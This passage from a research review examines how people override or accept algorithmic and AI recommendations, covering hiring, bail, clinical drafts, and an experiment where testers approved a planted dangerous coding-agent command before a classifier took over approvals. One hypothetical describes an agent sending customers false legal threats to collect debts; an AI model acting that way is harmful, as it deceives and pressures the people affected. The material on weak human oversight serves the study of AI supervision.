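Suppose a manager has two jobs to fill and ten applicants, five rated green, three yellow and two red. She hires one green and one yellow. The yellow hire counts as four exceptions, one for each green applicant she passed over. If she had hired both reds ahead of the eight better-rated applicants, she would have made 16 exceptions, the maximum. Her exception rate is therefore 4 out of 16, or 25%, although half of her hires went against the test. The average rate across the firms was 22%, which does not mean that 22% of hires went against the test.

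Managers who overruled the test more often hired workers who left sooner. Those with an exception rate one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed 6–7% less time. We would expect the opposite if managers overruled the test only when they knew better. The pattern also appears within individual applicant pools, where some applicants were passed over at first and hired in a later month. Greens and yellows who had been passed over for reds stayed roughly 14% and 12% longer than those reds. Greens who had been passed over for yellows stayed only 4% longer than those yellows, a difference that could be due to chance.

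Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster work, though they could check this only for the quarter of hires with data on output per hour. A bigger weakness is that they could not see job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant only because every green one had turned her down would appear to have overruled the test. The result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The firms also did not assign discretion at random, and their recruiters rarely supervised the people they hired, so the recruiters had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

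Overrides by retail merchants had more mixed results. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, report on an experiment at a seller of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven inventory tool. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. A plausible explanation is that the tool had little sales history to learn from for those products, while merchants could notice things that were not yet in the data.

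### Four patterns and their support

Taken together, the studies suggest four patterns:

1. Front-line staff keep formal authority over the decision.
2. They override the tool often, with little gain in results.
3. A recommendation shifts real authority by giving people cover for their mistakes.
4. How far authority moves depends more on the limits that management puts on overrides than on the tool's accuracy.

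The evidence that front-line staff keep formal authority is strong for the workplaces studied. Inspectors, recruiters, social workers and merchants could all override the software. But researchers who want to study overrides will look for workplaces that allow them, so the studies probably overstate how common this authority is. An organization can also remove the right to override, as the Peruvian agency did, though it took that right from managers, and the analysts continued to handle their own cases.

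Authority can also move between levels of an organization while front-line jobs stay much the same. Labro, Lang and Omartian, in *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, found in census data on more than 25,000 American manufacturing plants in 2010 and 2015 that predictive analytics was associated with less delegation of decisions. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, found the reverse when they randomized the use of credit scores at a bank that lends to small businesses. The bank's credit committees became more productive, and managers got less involved in approving loans. The plant study found only a correlation, so the two results may not conflict. If they do, a likely reason is who got the information. Headquarters decided which data the plants collected, whereas the bank gave its scores to the committees that already made the decisions.

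It is also fairly well established that people often override these tools, though not every override is a considered judgement. Inspectors skipped about 70% of the algorithms' picks, but they ran out of time and also skipped 42% of their own.

How much people gain by overriding a tool depends a lot on the setting. The inspectors, the recruiters and, on average, the merchants gained little. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimate that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. The child-protection trial is the clearest evidence that overriding can help, because children were safer when teams used the score without deferring to it. The results for the Allegheny workers and the merchants' growing products also support this, and the Peruvian managers seem to have known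 something useful too.

Having information that the software lacks apparently doesn't explain the difference by itself, since recruiters had interviews and résumés and still chose worse. The social workers had a current allegation that bore directly on the decision, colleagues to argue with, and a clear idea of what the score left out. The better-performing judges were also more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to striking events. An organization deciding whether its staff should override a tool would do better to ask whether these conditions hold than to rely on the average.

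The evidence that recommendations protect decision-makers from blame comes mainly from bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges decide whether an arrested person must put up money to leave jail before trial. Judges already had access to a prediction of each defendant's risk when, in June 2011, a new policy began recommending against money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these cases with high-risk ones, which got no such recommendation. The new policy also required judges to consider the predictions, so Albright estimated how many had ignored them before and adjusted for it. After this adjustment, there was still a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions in cases close to the high-risk cut-off. Since judges already had the predictions, the recommendation should have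 changed little if it only gave them information. Albright attributes the increase to judges having less to fear from a mistake, because a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant is arrested again.

The change in judges' behaviour is well documented, but the explanation that the recommendation gave them cover against blame is an inference, because Albright observed only their decisions. Judges might also have treated the recommendation as a statement of what the court system wanted, or as an easy default in a decision that takes minutes. In the child-protection trial, the score did not lead teams to investigate more high-scoring children, even though a team that declined to investigate a child with a score of 20 would look terrible if the child were then hurt. That result can still fit the cover explanation if cover depends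 on an explicit recommendation, as Albright's distinction implies, because the tool in the trial gave a score without recommending what to do.

The idea that management's limits on overrides matter more than the tool's accuracy has the weakest support. Part of it is true by definition, since an organization that forbids overrides will have none. Testing the rest would require an experiment that varied both the tool's accuracy and the rules for overriding it, and none of these studies did that. The inspections pilot compared two algorithms, but they were about equally accurate, so it could not show whether accuracy matters.

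Three cases provide some indirect evidence that greater accuracy is neither sufficient nor necessary to shift authority over decisions. The inspectors' algorithms predicted violations much better than the inspectors did, but changed fairly little about where inspectors went because nobody required them to follow the list. In Peru, the agency moved an entire decision to software that seems to have been slightly worse at it than the managers. In Kentucky, a new policy changed judges' decisions a great deal even though the predictions had not improved.

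Hiring managers don't fit this pattern well, however. They had the same test and much the same freedom to ignore it, but some made far more exceptions than others, even at the same location, so neither the tool nor the rule can explain the difference. Allegheny County did set a limit by requiring workers to get a supervisor's approval to drop a case if a child's predicted risk of removal from home was 18 or higher on the 20-point scale. In those cases, Fogliato and colleagues found a slight tendency to follow the score even when it was wrong, as one would expect if limits matter. But these cases also had the most alarming scores, so it's hard to say how much of the effect came from the approval rule.

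### What one recorded decision leaves out

Each of these studies follows one defined decision, so effects on other parts of the work are easy to miss. A recruiter who gets used to the green rating might conduct shorter interviews or stop asking colleagues for their impressions. An inspector with a list of kitchens likely to have violations might search them more thoroughly. Neither change would be recorded as an override. In most of the studies, the case also arrives from outside, as a phone call, an application or an arrest, and the software helps someone choose between known options. The studies therefore can't show what happens when software also influences which options people consider or which problems they notice.

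These studies often lack results for the options that decision-makers turned down. A restaurant that nobody inspects has no violation count, and an applicant whom nobody hires has no length of service. Hoffman and colleagues got around this only for applicants whom the same firm hired later. The child-protection trial largely avoids the problem because hospital records cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. This is a good reason to give its favourable result about discretion more weight than a simple count of studies would.

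Most of the experiments were also short. The inspections pilot lasted under two months and the Peruvian one about five. That is too little time to find out whether people's judgement deteriorates once they rely on a tool, or whether managers tighten the rules after seeing how often staff ignore it. The hiring study follows firms for longer, and there the benefit of the test seemed to grow over time, perhaps because managers needed practice using it.

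Pricing at the online retailer Zalando is closer to how an agent works. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe a system in which algorithms price the vast majority of products, while managers monitor the prices and can override them. An algorithm's price presumably stands unless a manager steps in, whereas a restaurant inspection requires an inspector to act. Unchanged prices are therefore as hard to interpret as an override rate of zero for an agent.

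## Experiments on how people check AI output

When a manager approves an AI system's proposal at work, researchers usually can't tell whether she checked it. In an experiment, they can plant an error and see whether she catches it. This helps distinguish an approver who knows little from one who knows a lot but nearly always agrees with the system, which override rates alone can't do. If every informed approver would reject the planted error, the share of people who reject it is a rough estimate of how often approvers are informed. Researchers have planted errors in scores, drafted text and a coding agent's commands.

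### People and AI working together

Most experiments on people working with AI measure overall performance instead of planting errors in the AI's output. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. To compare tasks with different scoring, the paper used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation of the scores.

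People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the size of this loss depended on the task:

| Comparison with the better of the two alone | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
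| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Tasks that people did better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Tasks that the AI did better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The contrast between deciding and creating is weak evidence that people will handle drafted text better than scores. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, and their true average could be zero, although the gap between the two kinds of task is statistically significant (p = 0.006). The creation experiments also measured the quality of the finished product, which is a poor measure of whether people noticed the AI's mistakes. A physician who reads a complete draft and chooses whether to send it is performing a task closer to a decision task.

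Whether the people or the AI did better alone made a bigger difference. In one of the experiments, people made the final decision on two tasks after seeing predictions from an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done four percentage points better by accepting every prediction. At identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the results for the restaurant inspectors, who predicted violations less accurately than the algorithms and gained little by ignoring them.

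These results are mostly about prediction tools. The search for studies ended seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and about 85% of the results came from decisions between set options. The overall finding seems to still hold, at least in medicine. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not do better than the better of the two alone.

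The experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers had been right. Only ten studies gave such feedback. The average g was −0.17 (95% credible interval −0.37 to 0.00) without feedback and 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) with it. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, with averages of −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) without feedback and 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) with it.

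None of the studies varied feedback at random, and only 24 results combined it with explanations, so this is weak evidence that feedback caused the improvement. If feedback was the cause, long experience with a tool may not help much by itself. Even after five years in the job, a purchasing manager who never hears which approved invoices were wrong is in the same position as a participant who got no feedback.

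### Wrong scores and wrong drafts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of the bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each shown with a rating they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten of these ratings correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

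When the AI's suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A suggested rating is among the simplest kinds of AI output, and the radiologists could check it against the image in front of them.

Physicians who reviewed AI-drafted text also missed most of the errors in it. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) with 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians could edit a draft before "sending" it. On average they left the error in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician fixed all four. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians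 failed to fix the error. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes they would have made if they had written the replies themselves. A randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues, which NEJM Clinician summarizes, did have a comparison group. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group got suggestions without errors, while the other got some suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious mistakes. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and despite the course, those exposed to the faulty advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Part of the gap may reflect help that the comparison group got from error-free advice, as well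 as harm from the mistakes.

Fluent text might mislead people more than a bare score because it sounds confident. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. How hard the output is to check may matter more than whether it is a number or a paragraph. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of generative AI in medical education, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. If so, a one-line draft about clinic opening hours would be safer than a risk score that combines 200 variables.

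Unlike scores, drafts can leave things out. Some of the faulty replies in Biro and colleagues' experiment had harmful omissions. A radiologist can look at a wrong rating and disagree with it, but a physician reading a draft that lacks a warning has to think of the warning herself.

### When managers think an employee wrote the draft

How carefully people check a draft could also depend on who they think wrote it. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organization listed AI agents on its organizational or workflow charts. The managers came from a commercial research panel, and most used generative AI at least weekly, so these figures may be too high for companies in general.

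About a week later, 857 of the managers returned for an experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents with built-in errors. Everyone in a given field got the same documents, but the researchers told one group that they were drafted by an AI tool, another by an AI employee called ALEX-3, and a third by a human employee called Alex.

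The main measure of accuracy was the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors, and recall is the share of the errors that she flags. If she flags ten passages in documents with 17 errors and seven of her flags are right, her precision is 70%, her recall is 41% and her F1 score is 0.52. Managers who thought an AI tool had written the documents averaged about that precision and recall.

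Across all the managers, the label made no detectable difference. The F1 score was 0.003 lower with the AI employee than with the AI tool (standard error 0.019), and none of the other main outcomes differed significantly. Managers who thought a person had written the documents did no better. All three groups missed more than half of the errors, which is a firmer result than any the experiment found about labels.

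Wiles and colleagues also looked at managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on a chart. In this subgroup, the AI-employee label lowered the F1 score by about 0.07 from 0.44, a fall of 16%. Recall fell from 37% to about 30%. Requests for another reviewer rose by 22 percentage points from 50%, even though the experiment penalized managers who asked after catching most of the errors. Under the experiment's rules, asking was usually the right choice for managers who had missed so many errors, even if it could look like avoiding responsibility.

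The subgroup result is promising but not established. If the survey's 23% also holds for the managers who returned, the subgroup had about 190 people, or about 60 per label. Companies also chose whether to put agents on their charts, and those that did were larger and more often in technology. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, industry or managers' own use of AI produced the same pattern, and none did, but the companies may have differed in other ways. Bedard and colleagues (2026) registered the experiment in advance as *AI Framing and Review Behavior*. A comparison by organization chart does not appear in the public part of the registration, and the full analysis plan is not public.

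Later accounts often did not distinguish the subgroup from the full sample. Some of the researchers published the findings in *Harvard Business Review* in May 2026. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarizes that article and reports that errors identified fell by 18%, without limiting the result to companies with agents on their charts. O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, repeats the figure as a general finding. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which covers a July version of the paper, does explain that the label barely mattered for most managers.

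### Approving an agent's commands

Someone supervising an agent may have to approve dozens of small actions instead of checking one document. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what behaviour. Partway through each session, a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the usual permission requests. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

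Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline fits Mitchell and colleagues' account of approval fatigue. But Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic announced the experiment together with its decision to turn on "auto mode" by default for most of its subscription plans, and used the result to justify that decision. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that judges whether each command is dangerous) reviews commands in place of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that can work for longer without interruption. It also gives no rate of false alarms for the experiment, and a classifier that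 blocked every command would have scored 100%. These are good reasons to be careful about comparing people with the classifier, but they do much less to explain why 910 people approved a dangerous command.

The new default also changed who approves the agent's actions. Users who answer permission requests approve each command themselves. In auto mode, the classifier approves most commands under rules that come largely from Anthropic, though organizations can add their own. The restaurant inspectors kept their discretion even though they used it to little benefit, but here evidence that people checked badly became a reason to stop asking them. Users can still switch auto mode off, and Anthropic recommends that they personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

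The experiments with wrong or faulty output had the following results:

| What people checked | Who checked it | How much was faulty | How they did on the faulty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suggested rating beside a mammogram | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 suggestions | Rated 20–46% correctly, depending on experience |
| Drafted replies to patients | 20 physicians | 4 of 18 drafts | Corrected 33% on average |
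| Job descriptions or budgets | 713 managers who submitted reviews | Errors in every document | Caught about 41% of the errors |
| A coding agent's commands | 1,053 paid testers | 1 command per session | Refused 13.6% |

The results indicate that automation bias extends from scores to drafts and to agents' commands, though its strength may differ. In terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, the approvers in all of these experiments were poorly informed much of the time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the bias is stronger with agents, but that remains an open question. The last column doesn't show that people check actions worse than text, because the faults differed in how obvious they were, the reviewers differed in skill, and nobody gave the same people all of these tasks.

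### Overriding often, for little gain

In the field studies, people often departed from prediction tools and usually gained little by it. In the experiments with drafts and commands, people mostly accepted output they should have rejected. An organization might limit the discretion of inspectors who ignore a good list, but limiting the discretion of physicians who send faulty drafts would make things worse.

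Part of this contrast arises because an override rate includes every departure from the tool, while the share of errors caught includes only justified ones. The managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment intervened fairly often, and about 30% of their flags marked passages that contained no error. To say whether people override agents less often than they override scores, we would also need to know how often the physicians rewrote sound drafts and how often the testers refused safe commands.

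The rest of the contrast probably comes from how the work was arranged. The inspectors ranked restaurants before they saw the algorithms' picks, so they had their own plans to fall back on. The physicians and managers started from a finished draft, and the testers had little reason to think about a command until the agent proposed it. The inspectors and testers also mostly did whatever let them get on with their work. An inspector could ignore the list and carry on with his usual round, but a tester who refused a command held up the task.

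If this explanation is right, we would expect people to override agents more often when they write down their own answer first, or when refusing one action doesn't stop the rest of the job. These experiments tested neither arrangement. For now, the second pattern doesn't seem to apply to agents, at least as a claim about how often people override.

The other half of the pattern, that people's overrides add little, has better support. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that it will hold most often where the AI is better at the task than the reviewer. AI systems have improved a great deal since the study's literature search ended in 2023, so this is probably true of more tasks now. Review may still be useful in those cases, because a reviewer who is worse than the AI on average may have information about a particular case that the AI lacks, as the child-protection teams did about new allegations.

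### Cover for mistakes

Albright explained the Kentucky bail decisions by arguing that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if things go wrong. The experiments on checking barely test this, because they involved no real patients or employers who could blame anyone for a missed error. Wiles and colleagues came closest by asking managers to divide 100 points of responsibility for the documents. Managers who thought they had used an AI tool gave themselves an average of 59 points and the AI system 14.

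In the full sample, calling the AI an employee had no clear effect on these shares of responsibility. In the subgroup with agents on their charts, managers gave themselves about 9 points less and the AI about 8 points more. The difference between this subgroup and the other managers is statistically weaker here than for accuracy or requests for another reviewer. If the effect is real, it resembles the third pattern, but a judge has cover if other people blame her less, and these shares only show how responsible the managers felt. Wiles and colleagues point out that a company cannot discipline an AI system as it would an employee, so a manager may feel protected and still have to explain to her boss why she signed.

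Managers can also protect themselves from blame by asking for a second reviewer. When this was free, about 97% of the managers in the AI-tool group asked for one. Again, they may have been acting out of prudence, since they had 20 minutes to check five documents.

People may also get a kind of cover earlier, from how they instruct an AI. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues had participants report the results of die rolls, with more money for higher numbers. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. In another condition, they delegated the reporting to a machine by setting a goal somewhere between maximizing accuracy and maximizing profit, so they could get false reports without explicitly asking for them. Only 12–16% of them chose full honesty.

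Köbis and colleagues' experiment tested deliberate cheating rather than honest mistakes. Participants had little outside blame to fear in any condition, so setting a goal seems to have protected their opinion of themselves more than their reputation. The experiment still points to an effect that studies of prediction tools could not show, because inspectors and judges don't give a risk score a goal. If a sales manager tells an agent to "get the overdue accounts paid by Friday" and it sends customers false threats of legal action, she can say, perhaps truthfully, that she never asked for that. But giving the instruction that way also spared her from deciding what she would allow.

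People may also find it socially easier to delegate to an AI than to a colleague. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) reports field experiments in which AI partners edited text and chose images. It argues that people have no relationship or standing to protect when they hand work to an AI. A manager who hesitates to ask a colleague to send a misleading letter, because the colleague would think less of her, might be more willing to ask an AI.

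### What artificial tasks leave out

Several features of these experiments could make people look worse at checking AI output than they are at work. A physician who has treated a patient for ten years may spot a wrong dose in a draft because she remembers prescribing a different one. A programmer working on her own company's code has more to lose from a destructive command than a tester in a practice environment. Organizations can also catch errors later, through a pharmacist, an auditor or a customer who complains.

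Other features could make people seem better at checking than they are. In two of the experiments, between a fifth and a third of the outputs were faulty. A reviewer who keeps finding mistakes has a reason to keep looking, but she may stop if only one draft in 500 is wrong. Anthropic's experiment had a more realistic error rate, with one dangerous command per session, and it had the lowest detection rate. Its testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful if it had any effect.

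Most of the medical experiments also give participants a complete case file. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from written vignettes or structured tasks, whereas in a real consultation the AI makes its suggestion while the physician is still asking questions. The suggestion could therefore affect what she asks next. An experiment that gives everyone the same complete file can measure how often people accept a wrong answer, but it can't detect this effect.

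The researchers also decided in advance who would review what, and participants had to follow those rules. At work, a physician tired of correcting drafts can stop opening them, and a programmer tired of permission requests can turn them off. These experiments therefore provide almost no evidence on whether front-line staff keep formal authority, or on how much management's limits matter compared with the system's accuracy. Records of live use can show how people change these arrangements, but they rarely show which accepted drafts and commands were wrong.

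## Clinicians' use of AI-drafted replies to patients

Many clinics let patients write to them through a patient portal, a secure website or app linked to the medical record. Olsen (2026) reports in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* that the number of patient messages rose 153% between 2020 and 2025. In April 2023 Epic, which sells medical record systems, announced a pilot in which a language model drafts replies for clinicians. According to the American Society of Nephrology's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, many health systems have since introduced such drafts widely. The record system logs whether a clinician starts from a draft, so researchers can see how clinicians use an assistant in their ordinary work.

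### From the patient's message to the reply

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI drafting worked at Stanford. When a message arrived, one language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) sorted it into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, which combined the patient's message with the latest clinic note and details such as age and allergies. A stronger model, GPT-4, then wrote a draft. The clinician saw the message and the draft together and could click one button to start from the draft or another to start a blank reply. She then edited the draft or wrote her own reply, and sent it.

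AI drafts could affect three decision rights: whether to reply, who replies and what the reply says. Formally, none changes, because a member of staff still sends every message. But real authority could shift. A nurse who used to forward questions about side effects to a physician might answer them herself once she has a draft, and a physician might give advice from a draft that she would not have thought of herself.

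### How often clinicians start from a draft

The usual measure is the draft utilization rate, the share of replies in which a clinician used the AI's draft, as the study defines "used". Garcia and colleagues counted a draft as used when the clinician clicked "start with draft". The 162 clinicians in their study averaged 20% over five weeks in July and August 2023. Clinical pharmacists averaged 44%, primary care physicians and advanced practitioners 15%, and primary care nurses 11%. The study included only eight pharmacists and four primary care nurses, so one or two people's habits could account for much of the difference.

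In *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*, Afshar, Gao and colleagues (2024) followed 27 physicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system from April to December 2023. The physicians used 17.5% of the 7,605 drafts that GPT-4 produced. The health system then added 17 nurses to the group and provided more training, and use rose to 35.8% over the next two months. The combined figure does not show whether any physician behaved differently, so the rise doesn't mean that the physicians came to trust the drafts.

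*Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports a usage rate of 12% at nine clinics in Colorado. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 19.4% among 75 health professionals in New York. The exception is a Dutch hospital in Groningen, where clinicians started from the draft in 58% of replies, according to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025).

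| Where and when | Who | Reported use | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, July–August 2023 | 162 clinicians | 20% | Replies with a draft available, averaged across clinicians |
| Wisconsin, April–December 2023 | 27 physicians | 17.5% | Drafts generated |
| Wisconsin, December 2023–February 2024 | 44 clinicians, including 17 nurses | 35.8% | Drafts generated |
| Colorado, September 2023–March 2024 | 166 users | 12% | Drafts generated |
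| New York, October 2023–August 2024 | 75 health professionals | 19.4% | Drafts shown to staff |
| Groningen, March–June 2024 | 100 clinicians | 58% | Replies sent |

The Groningen clinicians may have been unusually willing to use drafts, because they had to complete an online course before they got access. They each sent only about nine replies in 16 weeks, and the share of replies that used a draft ranged from 21% in oncology to 100% of the 27 replies in orthopaedics.

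These results are now old, because GPT-4 wrote the drafts at Stanford and in Wisconsin, Colorado and Groningen, and much stronger models have appeared since. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025, most of which used simulated or de-identified messages. In the live pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them.

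Better drafts might change this. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 patient messages, drafted by two systems that hospitals ran themselves. They judged these replies better than Epic's drafts and thought they would need less editing, but the study did not observe anyone using the drafts at work. Results from improving prompts are mixed. When the Wisconsin team rewrote its prompt, physicians gave fewer drafts a "thumbs down" (8.2%, down from 12.0%) but did not use more of them. In New York, use rose from 12% to 20% as the prompts improved.

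### What counts as using a draft

A clinician who clicks "start with draft" may then delete the whole draft. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues therefore compared each draft with the message the clinician sent, using BLEU-1, a score that measures how many words two texts have in common. Clinicians began 529 of the 919 replies from a draft, and only 227 of those scored 10% or more. The utilization rate is therefore 58% if every reply begun from a draft counts, or 25% if only those scoring at least 10% count.

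The 10% threshold is a low bar for saying that a clinician relied on a draft, yet it may also exclude some replies that kept a fair amount of the draft. Replies below the threshold had a median of 0.58 on a second overlap score, ROUGE-1, compared with 0.16 for replies that began from a blank page.

An overlap rule can also count a reply as using the draft when a click rule does not. Suppose a patient writes that her ankle is still swollen, and the AI drafts this reply: "I'm sorry your ankle is still swollen. Please keep it raised when you can, and take paracetamol if it hurts. If the swelling gets worse, call the clinic." The physician reads the draft, clicks "start blank reply" and types: "Please keep it raised when you can. I'd also like an X-ray, so I've booked one for Thursday at 10."

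She did not use the draft under the click rule, but she did under a 10% overlap rule applied to every reply, because seven of her 20 words (35%) match the draft. The Groningen study would have recorded her message as a blank reply, because it applied the threshold only to replies that began from a draft. Neither rule would detect a physician who read the draft, agreed that the patient should call if the swelling got worse, and said so in her own words.

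The studies also use different denominators. Garcia and colleagues counted only replies for which a draft was available. English and colleagues divided the 2,596 drafts that staff used by all 21,323 drafts that the system generated, including any for messages that nobody answered. The resulting Colorado rate of 12% therefore doesn't measure how often staff who were writing a reply rejected the draft. If staff had answered only one message in five, they would have used a draft for 61% of their replies.

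The measured rate of use also depends on how researchers average the results. The Stanford figure of 20% gives every clinician equal weight, however many replies each one sent. When all the replies are pooled, clinicians used about 14% of the available drafts. The 20% figure better describes the typical clinician's behaviour, while the pooled figure is a better guide to how many patients received a reply that began as a draft.

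Clinicians often make large changes to the drafts they use. In Wisconsin, physicians sent only 202 drafts, or 2.6% of those generated, with almost no changes. Afshar and colleagues also sorted all the drafts by how closely they matched the final message. Only 704 were at least "similar", so physicians must have changed at least 623 of the 1,327 used drafts enough for them to count as "different".

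### Whether to reply, and when

The New York system drafted a reply to every message, but 80% of the messages got no response. Many patients probably wrote only to say thank you, and staff may have dealt with other messages by phone. With a draft ready, staff still decided whether to reply, although they had more text to look through.

When a patient's message needs no reply, an unsent draft is weak evidence of what staff thought of it. A physician who doesn't answer "Thanks, see you in May!" has decided that the message needs no reply, and may have found nothing wrong with the draft.

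Drafts may affect how soon clinicians reply. The largest live study, which *JAMA Network Open* published in 2026, covers 983,154 first replies by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University's medical centre between March 2023 and May 2025. According to a summary of the results in *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026), patients waited 8.6% longer for a reply after the hospital introduced Epic's drafting tool in December 2024, but replies for which clinicians used a draft came 29.5% faster.

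Clinicians chose which drafts to use, and they probably used them more often for easy messages that they would have answered quickly anyway. The result therefore doesn't show that they could cut waiting times by almost 30% if they used every draft. Overton's (2026) headline, *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, emphasizes the faster replies, but the article also reports the longer waits after the tool was introduced.

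The Columbia study found no overall change in how much clinicians worked after hours. But when a patient wrote outside working hours, using a draft was associated with a 4.5-percentage-point increase in after-hours replies. For daytime questions about test results, it was associated with a 3.7-point decrease. Yesil suggests that having a draft makes it easier to answer from home in the evening. That is plausible, but clinicians may also have used drafts more on evenings when they had already decided to clear their inboxes. The after-hours results also changed depending on how the researchers defined working hours.

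### Who replies

In Colorado, the drafts seem to have helped nurses answer messages they would otherwise have passed on. Nine of the 12 nurses who responded to a survey agreed that they could handle more messages without forwarding them, compared with three of 14 medical assistants. Half of the nurses also said the drafts helped them stay within their scope of practice, the work their profession allows them to do.

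If nurses do forward fewer messages, some real authority has moved from physicians to nurses. Similarly, managers at the bank that Paravisini and Schoar studied became less involved in loan approvals after credit committees received scores. In both cases, the software gave information or wording to people who would otherwise have asked someone more senior.

The credit committees already had the job of making loan decisions, whereas a nurse with a convincing draft might answer a question that a physician should have seen. English and colleagues surveyed the nurses but did not report how many messages the nurses forwarded or whether their answers were right. The small group of primary care nurses at Stanford disliked the drafts and seldom used them. English and colleagues suggest that groups may differ in this way because they receive different kinds of messages.

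### What the reply says

The best evidence that drafts change the content of replies comes from San Diego. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a study from the summer of 2023 in which 52 volunteer physicians were randomly assigned to get GPT-4 drafts either immediately or three weeks later. The study also compared them with 70 physicians who did not take part.

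With drafts available, physicians' replies were 17.9% longer (95% confidence interval 10.1% to 26.2%). Physicians also spent 21.8% longer reading before they began to reply (5.2% to 41.0%), while the time they spent writing did not change significantly. The comparison covers all their replies, including those they started without using a draft, so it is not biased by physicians choosing drafts for easy messages.

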